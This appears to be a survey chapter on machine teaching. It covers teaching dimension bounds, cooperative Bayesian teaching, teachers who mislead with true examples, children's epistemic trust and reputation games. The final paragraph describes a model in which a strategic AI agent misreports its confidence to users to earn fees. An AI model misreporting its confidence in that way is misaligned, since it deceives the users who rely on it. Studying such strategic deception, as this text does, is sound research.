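The classic teaching dimension can be far above or far below the VC dimension *d*. The "no object" class has VC dimension 1, since none of its hypotheses labels two objects positive, but its teaching dimension is *n*. For an example of the opposite, suppose a class has one hypothesis for each of the 1,024 labellings of ten objects, and each hypothesis also has an extra object that it alone labels positive. The VC dimension is 10, but the teaching dimension is 1, because showing a hypothesis's extra object is enough to identify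 it.

A small VC dimension *d* guarantees short lessons if the teacher and learner may use a convention. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) traces the results. Kuhlmann proved in 1999 that one example is enough when *d* = 1. In 2015, Simon and Zilles asked whether the recursive teaching dimension is at most a constant times *d*. Chen, Cheng and Tang obtained a bound of order $d\,2^d$ in 2016. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reduced this to order $d^2$, which does not settle Simon and Zilles's question.

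To prove such a bound, it is enough to show that every class of VC dimension *d* contains a hypothesis with a short classic teaching set. Removing that hypothesis can't raise the VC dimension, so the argument applies again to the remaining hypotheses. The general proofs so far find such a hypothesis with a greedy method that repeatedly adds the *k* labelled points that leave the fewest hypotheses. Compton and colleagues constructed classes for which, if *k* is below a small multiple of *d*, the teaching sets this method produces keep growing with the number of hypotheses. But these classes contain hypotheses with short teaching sets, so the result shows a limit of the method but is not evidence against the conjecture.

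A linear bound on the recursive teaching dimension in terms of the VC dimension would need a constant greater than 1, as a class found by Manfred Warmuth shows. The class is defined on five points arranged in a circle. Five of its hypotheses label only two neighbouring points positive, and the other five label only two neighbours and the point opposite them positive. For any two points, each of the four possible labellings occurs in at least two of the ten hypotheses, so two examples never single out a hypothesis. The recursive teaching dimension is 3, but the VC dimension and the no-clash dimension are both 2.

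No known class has a no-clash dimension greater than its VC dimension, and whether one exists is also open. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) offers a proof that no finite class does, but the proof contains an error. It sets hypotheses aside in rounds and assumes that in every round, *d* examples can single out at least one remaining hypothesis, where *d* is the VC dimension. This assumption would also limit the recursive teaching dimension to *d*, and it fails in the first round on Warmuth's class.

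In October 2026, *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* proved the inequality for one family of classes. The graphs are networks that one can draw without crossing lines, and each hypothesis consists of a node and its neighbours. Two examples are always enough to teach a hypothesis, whereas the best earlier bound was five. Deciding whether one example is enough is NP-complete, so the best convention can be hard to find even when short lessons exist.

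The linear bound for recursive teaching appears to have still been open in November 2026, when *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cited the quadratic bound. The paper's own result is about sample compression, a related problem in which someone must keep a small part of a labelled sample and reconstruct all its labels from that part. For rectangles, four positive examples are enough, one for each side. A teacher needs only two because it can choose opposite corners, which a given sample may not contain.

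An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon proved that a compressed sample of order $d^2\log^2 d$ examples is enough for any class of VC dimension *d*. The best earlier bound that depended only on *d* was exponential. Whether order $d$ examples are enough is also open, according to *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026).

### What an adversary gains from a convention

All these savings assume a benevolent teacher. In the example with *n* objects, suppose that object 3 is positive but the teacher wants the learner to believe "no object".

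When the true hypothesis is "exactly object 3", an honest adversary can't teach a classic learner "no object", because true examples never eliminate the true hypothesis. Even if the adversary shows every object except object 3, the learner can't tell the two hypotheses apart. If it shows nothing, all the hypotheses remain. But if the learner assumes "no object" by default, the adversary can succeed by showing nothing.

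| Teacher and truth | Classic learner | Learner that assumes "no object" |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, no object is positive | Needs *n* examples | Needs none |
| Benevolent, object 3 is positive | Needs one example | Needs one example |
| Adversarial and silent, object 3 is positive | Remains undecided | Believes "no object" |

The adversary gives up nothing by this deception and makes no false statement. A customer who knows that the mechanic mentions only defects will take silence to mean that the car is fine.

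This happens even though the convention meets Goldman and Mathias's condition. The adversary in that condition must pass on the benevolent teacher's example, "object 3 is positive", and can only add to it. An adversarial teacher chooses the whole lesson and can leave that example out. The condition therefore protects the learner when an adversary adds to a benevolent teacher's lesson, but not when the teacher is adversarial.

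The learner can give up some of the saving for more safety. Suppose it accepts "no object" only after seeing that objects 1 to *k* are negative. This saves *n* − *k* examples compared with classic teaching, but an adversary can show the same *k* true examples whenever the positive object is one of the other *n* − *k*. In this class, each example saved therefore adds one case in which an honest adversary can make the learner wrongly believe "no object". With 100 objects and *k* = 60, the convention saves 40 examples and leaves 40 such cases.

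In any class, a convention that reduces the number of examples needed to teach a hypothesis also lets an adversary mislead the learner. If $T(c)$ contains fewer examples than the smallest classic teaching set for $c$, at least one other hypothesis $c'$ agrees with all of them. When $c'$ is true, an adversary can show $T(c)$ with every label correct, and the learner will conclude $c$. For instance, a learner that assumes the smallest rectangle will infer a tiny one if the teacher shows two neighbouring points from the middle of a large one.

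A ranking limits which false beliefs an honest adversary can teach, because the learner will adopt a false hypothesis only if it prefers that hypothesis to the true one. If the default is "no object", the only false belief the adversary can teach is that no object is positive when one is. It cannot teach "exactly object 5" when object 3 is the positive one, and it cannot mislead the learner when no object is positive.

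That may be the expensive mistake for a customer. One remedy is to choose some parts at random and ask to see them. If the mechanic must show them truthfully, checking 60 of 100 parts has a 60% chance of exposing a hidden defect.

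## Learners who reason about why an example was chosen

The conventions in the previous section worked because teacher and learner had agreed on them in advance. A teacher-aware learner can sometimes do without an agreement by working out why a teacher with a certain aim would choose this example over another. On the rectangle grid, a learner that expects help can arrive at the smallest-rectangle convention by itself, because a helpful teacher would mark opposite corners. A teacher who expects this inference does best to mark those corners.

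*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) expressed this mutual dependence as a pair of equations. Its learner is Bayesian, so it gives each hypothesis a probability instead of only keeping or discarding it.

### The paired equations

Let $P(h)$ be the learner's belief in hypothesis $h$ before the lesson, and $P_L(h \mid d)$ its belief after seeing the data $d$. Let $P_T(d \mid h)$ be the probability that the teacher shows $d$ when $h$ is true. The learner applies Bayes' rule to the teacher's choice:

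$$P_L(h\mid d)=\frac{P_T(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P_T(d\mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

The teacher chooses data according to the belief in the truth that they would produce:

$$P_T(d\mid h)=\frac{P_L(h\mid d)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{d'}P_L(h\mid d')^{\alpha}},$$

where $d$ and $d'$ must be true if $h$ is true. The exponent $\alpha$ is the helpfulness parameter.

Suppose one true example would leave the learner with a belief of 0.8 in the truth and another would leave it with 0.4. A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ shows the better example twice as often as the worse one, and a teacher with $\alpha = 2$ shows it four times as often. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the teacher comes to show only the better example. With $\alpha = 0$, the teacher chooses either example with equal probability. With $\alpha = -1$, it shows the worse example twice as often.

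Shafto and colleagues preferred a graded choice of examples to always picking the best one, because a teacher may be mistaken about what the learner assumes. They set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) places ordinary machine teaching at the other extreme, where the teacher always picks the best data and the learner doesn't reason about the choice.

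The restriction to true data makes little difference when $\alpha$ is positive, because a false example would lower the learner's belief in the truth and a helper would rarely choose it. When $\alpha$ is negative, the restriction is essential, because the teacher would otherwise lie. At $\alpha = -1$, a true example that leaves the learner evenly divided between two hypotheses has a weight of 2. A false example that leaves the learner with a belief of 0.01 in the truth has a weight of 100, and one that reduces the belief to zero has an infinite weight. *Inferring the truth from deception* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2023) therefore describes a teacher with a negative $\alpha$ as deceptive but unable to lie overtly, which makes it an honest adversarial teacher in the terms used so far.

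### Three tiles and six boats

Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011), in *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, extended the model to negative values of $\alpha$ with a game that is small enough to work through by hand. A boat lies somewhere in a row of three tiles, and the rest is water. It may be a long boat covering all three tiles, one of two medium boats covering two neighbouring tiles, or one of three small boats covering a single tile. All six are equally likely. The teacher knows which boat it is, hides one tile and shows the learner the other two. (Warner and colleagues also had students play the game, with results that belong with the other experiments on people.)

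The table shows the teacher's choices for the long boat when the teacher assumes the learner is naive. A naive learner divides its belief equally among the boats that fit what it sees.

| Tile hidden | Boats that fit | Naive learner's belief in the long boat | Helper, $\alpha = 1$ | Misleader, $\alpha = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Long, right-hand medium | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Middle | Long | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
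| Right | Long, left-hand medium | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/5 |

The helper's weights are the beliefs, 1/2, 1 and 1/2, which sum to 2, so it hides the middle tile with probability 1/2. The misleader's weights are the reciprocals, 2, 1 and 2, which sum to 5, so it hides the middle tile with probability 1/5.

When the true boat is the medium one on the left, hiding any one tile leaves one other boat possible. Hiding the right tile leaves the long boat, hiding the middle tile leaves the small boat on the left, and hiding the left tile leaves the small boat in the middle. The learner's belief in the truth is 1/2 in every case, so both the helper and the misleader hide each tile with probability 1/3.

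Now the learner sees a ship on the left tile, a ship on the middle tile, and a hidden tile on the right. Only the long boat and the left-hand medium boat fit. A naive learner gives each a probability of 1/2. A teacher-aware learner compares how often the teacher would have hidden the right tile for each boat. If the teacher is a helper, its belief in the long boat is

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/3}=\frac{3}{7}\approx 0.43,$$

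and if the teacher is a misleader, it is

$$\frac{2/5}{2/5+1/3}=\frac{6}{11}\approx 0.55.$$

If the boat were long, a helper would often have shown both ends to prove it. When a helper doesn't show both ends, the hidden tile is therefore more likely to be water. A misleader would avoid showing both ends of a long boat, so not seeing them is no evidence against one. The same true data should therefore move the learner's beliefs in opposite directions depending on the teacher's motive.

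Both shifts are small because a teacher with $\alpha$ equal to 1 or −1 often acts against its own aim. A helper with an unlimited $\alpha$ would always hide the middle tile of a long boat, and the learner's belief in the long boat would fall to 0. A misleader at the opposite extreme would never hide that tile and would hide each of the others half the time. The learner's belief would then rise only to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 3/5, so the learner would still be unsure.

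### Further rounds of reasoning

The figures 3/7 and 6/11 come from a teacher who assumes the learner is naive. A teacher who knows that the learner reasons this way will change its choices, and the learner can anticipate the change. For the long boat, a helper in the second round uses the weights 3/7, 1 and 3/7, so it hides the right tile with probability 3/13 instead of 1/4. For the medium boat, the same update gives 32/99 instead of 1/3. The learner's belief in the long boat therefore falls slightly, from 0.429 to 0.417.

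The next table continues the calculation and adds a second display, in which the left tile is ship, the middle tile is hidden and the right tile is water. The boat is then either the small or the medium one on the left.

| Round | Helper: long boat, right tile hidden | Helper: small boat, middle tile hidden | Misleader: long boat, right tile hidden | Misleader: small boat, middle tile hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
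| Naive learner | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.375 | 0.545 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.309 | 0.552 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.264 | 0.541 | 0.585 |
| 10 | 0.462 | 0.128 | 0.547 | 0.571 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0 | 0.546 | 0.573 |

With a helper, the learner's belief in the long boat falls at first and then slowly returns to 1/2. This happens because a helper can identify the left-hand small boat exactly by hiding the tile on either side of the middle one, so it has little reason to hide the middle tile for that boat. The learner therefore comes to read a hidden middle tile between ship and water as a sign of the medium boat. As this reading becomes clearer, the helper hides the middle tile more often for the medium boat and the right tile less often. In the limit, it hides the right tile with probability 1/4 for both the medium and long boats, so a hidden right tile again leaves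 the learner evenly divided between them.

The gain comes from the other displays. Yang and colleagues measure it with a transmission index, which is the probability the learner assigns to the true hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses and the teacher's choices. For the boats, a naive learner scores 0.67 with a random teacher, 0.72 with a helper and 0.62 with a misleader. Once mutual reasoning has settled, the score rises to 0.83 with a helper but only to 0.63 with a misleader. A learner that knows its teacher is a misleader therefore still does worse than a naive learner with a random teacher.

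The reasoning that yields 0.83 is dangerous if the teacher is not a helper. Suppose the boat is the small one on the left, and a misleader hides the middle tile. The display is true, but a learner that has reasoned to the cooperative limit will be certain that the boat is the medium one. A true example has made this learner discard the truth, which never happens to a consistent learner. The learner has in effect built its own convention, which an adversary can exploit like any other.

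### When the reasoning settles

Yang and colleagues call the case $\alpha = 1$ cooperative inference. If all hypotheses and all data start out equally likely, the calculation begins with a table that has a row for each possible set of data and a column for each hypothesis. Each entry records how well the hypothesis fits the data. The learner divides each entry by its row total, the teacher then divides each entry by its column total, and they repeat these two steps. Mathematicians call this Sinkhorn scaling.

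For example, the sentence "some of the students passed" is true if only some passed or if all did, while "all of the students passed" is true only if all did. A naive listener who hears "some" gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. A listener who reasons about a helpful speaker gives "only some" a probability of 3/4 after one round of this reasoning, 5/6 after two and 7/8 after three, approaching 1 with further rounds. A classic teacher could never teach "only some" with these two sentences, because neither rules out "all".

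Yang and colleagues proved that, for tables with as many data sets as hypotheses, such communication can become perfect if and only if there is exactly one way to pair every hypothesis with a different data set that fits it. In the example, "all" is the only sentence that doesn't fit "some but not all", so only one pairing works.

The rounds of reasoning always converge in the cooperative case. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, proved this for tables of any shape, provided that every data set fits some hypothesis and every hypothesis fits some data set. The limit changes little if the starting table changes slightly, which matters because real teachers and learners rarely begin with identical assumptions. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) treats unequal starting probabilities and places the problem within optimal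 transport, the mathematics of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest cost. The limit still depends on the starting table. Shafto and colleagues note that the paired equations usually have several solutions, and that the teacher and learner need a common starting point to reach the same one.

A lesson can also consist of many examples shown one after another. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020), the teacher and learner recalculate the table after each example, using the learner's latest beliefs. The learner's beliefs converge on the truth, and in simulations they converged considerably faster than those of an ordinary Bayesian learner given random examples. The learner kept this advantage when its assumptions differed slightly from the teacher's.

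These results concern helpers. With a misleader, the boat game still settles, swinging above and below its limit by less each time, but other games don't. In another game, the teacher has one of two boxes of balls and shows the learner a ball from it. Box A is 80% red and 20% blue, and box B is 20% red and 80% blue. Both boxes contain both colours, so a ball of either colour is a true example.

A naive learner that sees a red ball favours box A by 4 to 1. A misleader with $\alpha = -1$ who holds box A therefore shows a red ball only one time in five. A learner that knows this takes red as evidence for box B, again by 4 to 1. But a misleader who foresees that will show red four times in five, which makes red evidence for box A again. Each further round reverses the one before, so the process never converges.

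In this game, each round raises the learner's odds to the power $\alpha$:

$$r_{k+1}=r_k^{\,\alpha}, \qquad r_0=4.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the odds stay at 4 to 1. With $\alpha = 2$ they become 16 to 1, then 256 to 1, until colour identifies the box almost perfectly. With $\alpha = -1/2$ they go from 4 to 0.5 and then to about 1.4, approaching even odds. With $\alpha = -2$ the swings grow with every round. The equations for a misleader with $\alpha = -1$ have a solution in which the teacher shows both colours equally often and the learner ignores the colour, but the parties can't reach it from this starting point by taking turns to outguess each other.

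When the teacher is trying to mislead, it matters how many rounds of reasoning each side carries out. *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) argues that a deceiver who expects trust has reason to show true data that point to a false conclusion, while one who expects suspicion does better to show data that reveal as little as possible. Alister and colleagues apply this to the rectangle game. If the teacher expects the learner to draw a tight rectangle around the positive points, a learner that knows this should draw a loose one. If the teacher expects suspicion, it may place the points closer to the true outline, and a very loose guess is then a mistake. A learner that knows $\alpha$ exactly therefore still needs to know what the teacher believes about the learner.

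### Learners that follow a gradient

Sinkhorn scaling needs a list of all the hypotheses and all the data, which a learner that adjusts thousands of continuous weights doesn't have. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found a way for such a learner to account for the teacher's choice at each step.

In their set-up, every step begins with a random batch of 20 correctly labelled examples, from which the teacher picks one. A naive learner with weights $w$ and step length $\eta$ moves to $w-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of its error on the chosen example. The teacher wants the learner to reach the weights $w^*$ and picks the example that brings it closest. The gain from an example is the reduction in squared distance:

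$$G=\|w-w^*\|^2-\|w-\eta g-w^*\|^2=2\eta\,\langle w-w^*,\,g\rangle-\eta^2\|g\|^2.$$

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's weights can estimate this gain from the learner's predictions for the batch.

The teacher-aware learner assumes that the teacher picks each example with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta G}$. The number $\beta$ plays the part of the helpfulness parameter, positive for a helper and negative for an adversary. The learner doesn't know $w^*$, but it can move its weights towards values that would make the teacher's choice more likely. This adds a term to the update:

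$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta\,g-2\beta\eta^2\,(g-\bar g),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the batch, weighted by the probability that the learner gave to each choice. The learner moves further in the direction in which the chosen example differs from the others. With $\beta = 0$ it is an ordinary naive learner.

In a simplified case, suppose the learner has a single weight, which is below its target. The average example in the batch would raise the weight by 0.04. The learner adds or subtracts twice the difference between the chosen example's effect on the weight and this average.

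| Teacher | Learner assumes | Effect of the chosen example | Naive learner moves | Teacher-aware learner moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the most useful | A helper | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.22 |
| Picks the least useful | An adversary | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.07 |
| Picks at random | A helper | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 − 2 × 0.02 = −0.02 |

In the last row, the learner moves away from its target because it treats a randomly chosen example as a hint. A different random example might have pushed it too far the other way.

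Yuan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a learner aware of a helpful teacher makes at least as much progress in a step as a naive one. The conditions include that the chosen example moves the learner in a better direction than the runner-up would, and that $\beta$ is large enough.

The experiments covered regression, image classification, equation simplification, and inferring rewards from demonstrations. The teacher-aware learner converged within 2,000 steps, while in most tasks a naive learner with the same helpful teacher had made only limited progress by then. The improvement remained when the learner saw just one of the examples the teacher had passed over.

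The teacher-aware learner sees more data than a naive one, but this alone can't explain its gain, because a learner that used the whole batch did hardly better than one that used a single random example from it. Longer steps might account for part of the gain. With the typical settings in these tests, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\beta$ around 10,000, the additional term has a multiplier 20 times that of the ordinary step, and the naive learners had the same $\eta$. But longer steps did not help in a small map task where the teacher picked examples at random. A learner that assumed a helpful teacher had chosen them gained nothing, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to over-interpretation.

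They then repeated the earlier experiments with a teacher who always picked the least useful example, though every example was still true. A naive learner barely improved, but a learner that knew the teacher's aim and used a negative $\beta$ still learned effectively. This adversary is weaker than the one in the threshold problem who showed only 0 and 1. It picks from a random batch, and the learner also sees examples the teacher rejected, so the teacher cannot hide useful data. The learner also needs to know that the teacher is an adversary, since the same choice calls for opposite corrections in the first two rows of the table. If the learner is unsure, it has to infer the teacher's motive as well as the truth.

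### A teacher with a false target of its own

A teacher with a negative $\alpha$ wants the learner to doubt the truth but doesn't care what it believes instead. Many adversarial teachers want the learner to hold a particular belief, such as the attacker who wants a stop sign to pass for a speed limit sign, or the fertiliser seller. Ransom and colleagues note that separate payoffs for the sender and receiver could represent conflicting goals, and that they used $\alpha$ because it is relatively simple.

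For a teacher who wants the learner to believe a particular hypothesis $g$, the truth $h$ inside the belief has to give way to $g$:

$$P_T(d\mid h,g)=\frac{P_L(g\mid d)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{d'}P_L(g\mid d')^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma>0,$$

where $d$ and $d'$ must still be true if $h$ is true. The exponent $\gamma$ is positive because the teacher wants to raise a belief. It measures determination and has nothing to do with helpfulness. The truth now affects the choice only by limiting which data the teacher may show. If the teacher could lie freely, its choice would not depend on the truth at all, and a learner that knew this would learn nothing from the data.

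When the true boat is the medium one on the left, a misleader with $\alpha = -1$ who faces a naive learner hides each tile equally often, because every display leaves the learner with a belief of 1/2 in the truth. By contrast, a teacher who wants the learner to believe in the long boat always hides the right-hand tile, because the other two displays rule that boat out. A teacher whose target is the small boat in the middle always hides the left-hand tile. No true display is consistent with the small boat on the right, so all the weights for that target are zero and it lies outside the reachable set.

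The learner's best response changes too. Suppose it knows that the teacher wants it to believe in the long boat whatever the truth is, and it sees two ship tiles with the right tile hidden. With $\gamma = 1$ and a teacher who expects a naive learner, a true long boat leads to this display with probability 1/4, as it does with a helper. A medium boat on the left leads to it every time. The learner's belief in the long boat should therefore be

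$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1}=\frac{1}{5}.$$

A learner that knew only that the teacher was adversarial, and used $\alpha = -1$, would assign the long boat a probability of 6/11. This is higher than the naive 1/2, as this teacher wanted.

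## Learners who do not know whether the teacher is benevolent

A learner that knows its teacher's motive can correct for it, but more often the learner has to infer the motive from the same examples it uses to learn about the world.

Bayes' rule can handle both questions at once. Ransom and colleagues give the learner a belief about the teacher's strategy as well as about the truth. If the strategies differ only in the helpfulness parameter $\alpha$, the joint belief after seeing the data $d$ is

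$$P_L(h,\alpha\mid d)\;\propto\; P_T(d\mid h,\alpha)\,P(h)\,P(\alpha).$$

Summing this over the values of $\alpha$ gives the learner's belief in hypothesis $h$, and summing over the hypotheses gives its belief about the motive. Using the product $P(h)\,P(\alpha)$ means assuming that the motive doesn't depend on the truth, a simplification that Ransom and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption would not hold for a mechanic who is candid about cheap repairs and evasive about expensive ones.

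### Learning about the boat and the teacher together

In the game with three tiles and six possible boats, suppose the learner gives even odds to a helper ($\alpha = 1$) and a misleader ($\alpha = -1$), both of whom take it for a naive learner. If it sees a ship tile, a hidden tile and another ship tile, the boat must be long. A helper hides the middle tile of a long boat half the time, and a misleader does so one time in five. The chance that the teacher is a helper therefore rises from 1/2 to

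$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/5}=\frac{5}{7}.$$

If the learner sees ship, ship and a hidden tile, the boat could be the long one or the medium one on the left. The table shows how likely this display is in each case.

| | Helper | Misleader | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long boat | 15/60 | 24/60 | 39/60 |
| Medium boat | 20/60 | 20/60 | 40/60 |
| Sum | 35/60 | 44/60 | 79/60 |

All four combinations were equally likely beforehand, so the learner divides each one's likelihood by the total. The chance of a helper falls to 35/79, or about 0.44, and the chance of a long boat is 39/79, or about 0.49.

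The learner now knows almost nothing about the hidden tile. It would have given the long boat a probability of 3/7 if it had been sure the teacher was a helper, and 6/11 if it had been sure the teacher was a misleader. These opposite shifts nearly cancel, and they would have cancelled exactly if the learner had started with a 4/9 probability that the teacher was a helper.

The learner has still gained something, because its beliefs about the boat and the teacher are now linked. If it later uncovers the tile and finds a ship, the odds are 24 to 15 that the teacher is a misleader; if it finds water, the odds are even. Evidence about the teacher also changes what the learner infers about the boat. A learner that had already seen this teacher reveal a long boat would start with a 5/7 probability that the teacher is a helper, and the same display would then lower the probability of a long boat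 to 0.47.

The learner can judge the teacher even without uncovering a tile. Averaged over the six boats, a helper's display conclusively identifies the boat 43% of the time, and a misleader's does so 23% of the time. Nine conclusive displays in 20 games would favour a helper by about 9 to 1. This works because the rules require the teacher to show true tiles, so the learner can tell when a display is conclusive.

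The learner's conclusions also depend on which motives it considers possible. Ransom and colleagues describe a trusting receiver who allows for a helper or a careless teacher ($\alpha = 0$), but not for a misleader. If a hint looks informative, this receiver infers that the teacher chose it with care and reads even more into it. An adversary can exploit this by giving a hint that seems to point clearly to the wrong answer. A suspicious receiver, who also allows for $\alpha = -1$, is harder to exploit. In the model, an adversary facing a suspicious receiver divides its choices between misleading and uninformative hints, because a misleading hint may win trust but also reveals some real information.

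### Ignorance and ill will

So far the teacher has always known the truth. Real teachers can be wrong without meaning any harm, and a learner that hears a false answer must decide whether the teacher is ignorant or deceptive. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, modelled how young children do this when they learn words. Their model separates the teacher's knowledge $k$ from its motive $m$:

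$$P(s,k,m\mid \ell)\;\propto\;P(\ell\mid s,k,m)\,P(s)\,P(k)\,P(m),$$

where $s$ is the correct name of an object and $\ell$ is the name the teacher gives. Unlike the teacher in the boat game, this one may lie. When the child already knows that the object is a ball, $s$ is fixed and the answer is evidence about the teacher alone. When the object is new, the child has to infer all three.

*Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) uses a simplified version with four possible names. A knowledgeable teacher always knows the correct name, and an ignorant one guesses. A helpful teacher gives the name it believes is correct, and an unhelpful one picks one of the other three at random.

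| Teacher | Chance of giving the correct name |
|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | 1 |
| Knowledgeable and unhelpful | 0 |
| Ignorant and helpful | 1/4 |
| Ignorant and unhelpful | 1/4 |

A deceiver that does not know the answer still gives the correct one a quarter of the time by accident. Its own guess is wrong three times in four, and when it then picks one of the other three options, it has a one in three chance of picking the correct one.

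If a teacher is equally likely to be helpful or unhelpful, and equally likely to be knowledgeable or ignorant, then a helpful teacher is right five times as often as an unhelpful one, but a knowledgeable teacher is right only twice as often as an ignorant one. The teacher's helpfulness is therefore a better guide than the teacher's knowledge to whether the child should believe an answer.

Shafto and colleagues compared their model with the choices of four-year-olds in four published experiments. In one, the children preferred a speaker who had named familiar objects correctly over one who had named them wrongly, but the preference weakened when both speakers made some mistakes. In another, they trusted a teacher from their own preschool over a stranger until the familiar teacher began misnaming things. The children also sided with a majority against a single dissenter.

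The fourth experiment, by Mascaro and Sperber, concerned motive. An experimenter warned children that a puppet always told lies. The puppet then looked under two cups to see which one hid a sweet, and pointed to one of them. Four-year-olds chose the other cup about 77% of the time, whereas before the warning they had always followed the puppet. Three-year-olds followed it even after the warning.

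The model's predictions correlated with the four-year-olds' choices at 0.82. Shafto and colleagues fitted the model's starting beliefs to two of the experiments and set them by hand for the other two. In the puppet experiment, for example, they gave the warned child a strong belief that the puppet was unhelpful. The match there shows that a child who accepts the warning should pick the other cup, but the model did not predict that the child would accept it.

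The model explains the change between the ages of three and four by how much helpfulness children expect. The best fit for four-year-olds starts with a 0.6 chance that a teacher is helpful, and the best fit for three-year-olds with 0.9. Shafto and colleagues also made the younger children's expectation three times as resistant to evidence. If a child sees a teacher act unhelpfully once, the expected chance of help next time falls to

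$$\frac{1\times 0.6}{1+1}=0.30 \;\text{ at age four, and to }\; \frac{3\times 0.9}{3+1}\approx 0.68 \;\text{ at age three.}$$

The three-year-old still expects help after an experience that has turned the four-year-old against the teacher.

Three-year-olds might instead not understand the word "liar", as Shafto and colleagues acknowledge. An older experiment by Couillard and Woodward is evidence against this, because it didn't rely on the word. An adult pointed to the wrong cup ten times in a row, and three-year-olds kept being fooled. They did better when the adult marked the cup with an object instead of pointing, so they could learn that an adult might mislead them. Eaves and Shafto suggest that children associate pointing with help, though they warn that this rests on a single study.

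The 2012 fit also left open whether beliefs about the teacher's knowledge change with age, because it held them fixed between four-year-olds and three-year-olds. Eaves and Shafto let beliefs about both knowledge and helpfulness vary, and fitted the model to 24 experimental conditions from 11 studies, with participants ranging from eight-month-olds to adults. The expectation of help became weaker and more flexible between 18 months and five and a half years, while beliefs about knowledge showed no marked change. They point out that this result depends partly on which studies they included. In the sticker task, the adult knows where the sticker is but keeps pointing elsewhere. The model can explain this only as unhelpfulness, so any improvement on the task has to appear as a change in beliefs about helpfulness.

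If Eaves and Shafto are right, children get better at spotting deception by encountering it. They predict that children with older siblings or daycare experience should be better at this than others of the same age, but the studies they used did not test that prediction.

### Building credibility and spending it

These models treat the teacher's strategy as a fixed trait that the learner gradually infers. Losey and O'Malley (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*. They simulated a robot that learns which screws count as short from a person who points to one short screw at a time. Some people point to the longest of the short screws, which nearly reveals the boundary, and others point to any short screw. A robot that learned both the boundary and the person's habit made fewer errors than one that assumed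 everyone had the same habit. The robot that learned both did well even when it started with a wrong estimate of how common each habit was.

An adversary has a reason to disguise its habits, because a learner that judges teachers by their record will trust one that has behaved well. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses this problem for people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. Someone becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and may eventually gain by exploiting that reputation. An adversary can therefore imitate a helper while little is at stake and mislead the learner when the stakes are high.

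A two-round game shows how much a good record is worth. The learner initially thinks the teacher is equally likely to be a helper, who always tells the truth, or an adversary, who may lie. In each round the teacher answers a yes-or-no question, and the learner then finds out whether the answer was true. The adversary gains the stake times the probability the learner assigned to the wrong answer. The stake is 1 in the first round and $V$ in the second.

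If the adversary lies in the first round, the learner knows what it is and ignores its second answer. If it tells the truth, it can lie in the second round to a learner that trusts it more. Let $t$ be the probability that the learner gives to the first answer being true. After a true answer, the chance of a helper is $1/(2t)$. The adversary then compares

$$\text{lie at once: } t+\frac{V}{2}, \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } (1-t)+\frac{V}{2t}.$$

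In equilibrium, the adversary does equally well by lying at once or by giving a true first answer and lying later. If it always lied at once, a true first answer would prove that the teacher was a helper, so the adversary would do better to wait. If it always waited, the learner would believe every first answer, so the adversary would do better to lie at once.

| Stake in the second round | Adversary tells the truth in the first round | Chance of a helper after a true first answer |
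|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 78% |
| 5 | 61% | 62% |
| 20 | 84% | 54% |

An adversary with more to gain later will behave well more often now, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of benevolence. Accurate answers are evidence of a good motive only to the extent that an adversary would have given false ones. A learner that starts at even odds and assumes adversaries lie half the time, whatever the stakes, would be 94% sure that its teacher is benevolent after four true answers. An adversary waiting for a valuable fifth question could exploit that confidence.

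In this game, one lie exposes the adversary. Exposure is harder when an honest adviser can also be wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people with imperfect inside information about an asset. An opportunist among them can mislead the market repeatedly without being fully found out, because any false tip might have been an honest mistake. An adversary that never lies is also hard to identify. In the boat game, a helper would sometimes choose the same display as a misleader, whichever display that is, so no single display proves that the teacher is a misleader.

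*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who is unsure of both an AI agent's honesty and its ability. The agent sees whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user then either pays the agent to do the task or does it herself. An honest agent reports what it sees, while a strategic one aims to earn fees. A report of low confidence can raise the user's opinion of the agent's honesty and lower her opinion of its ability.

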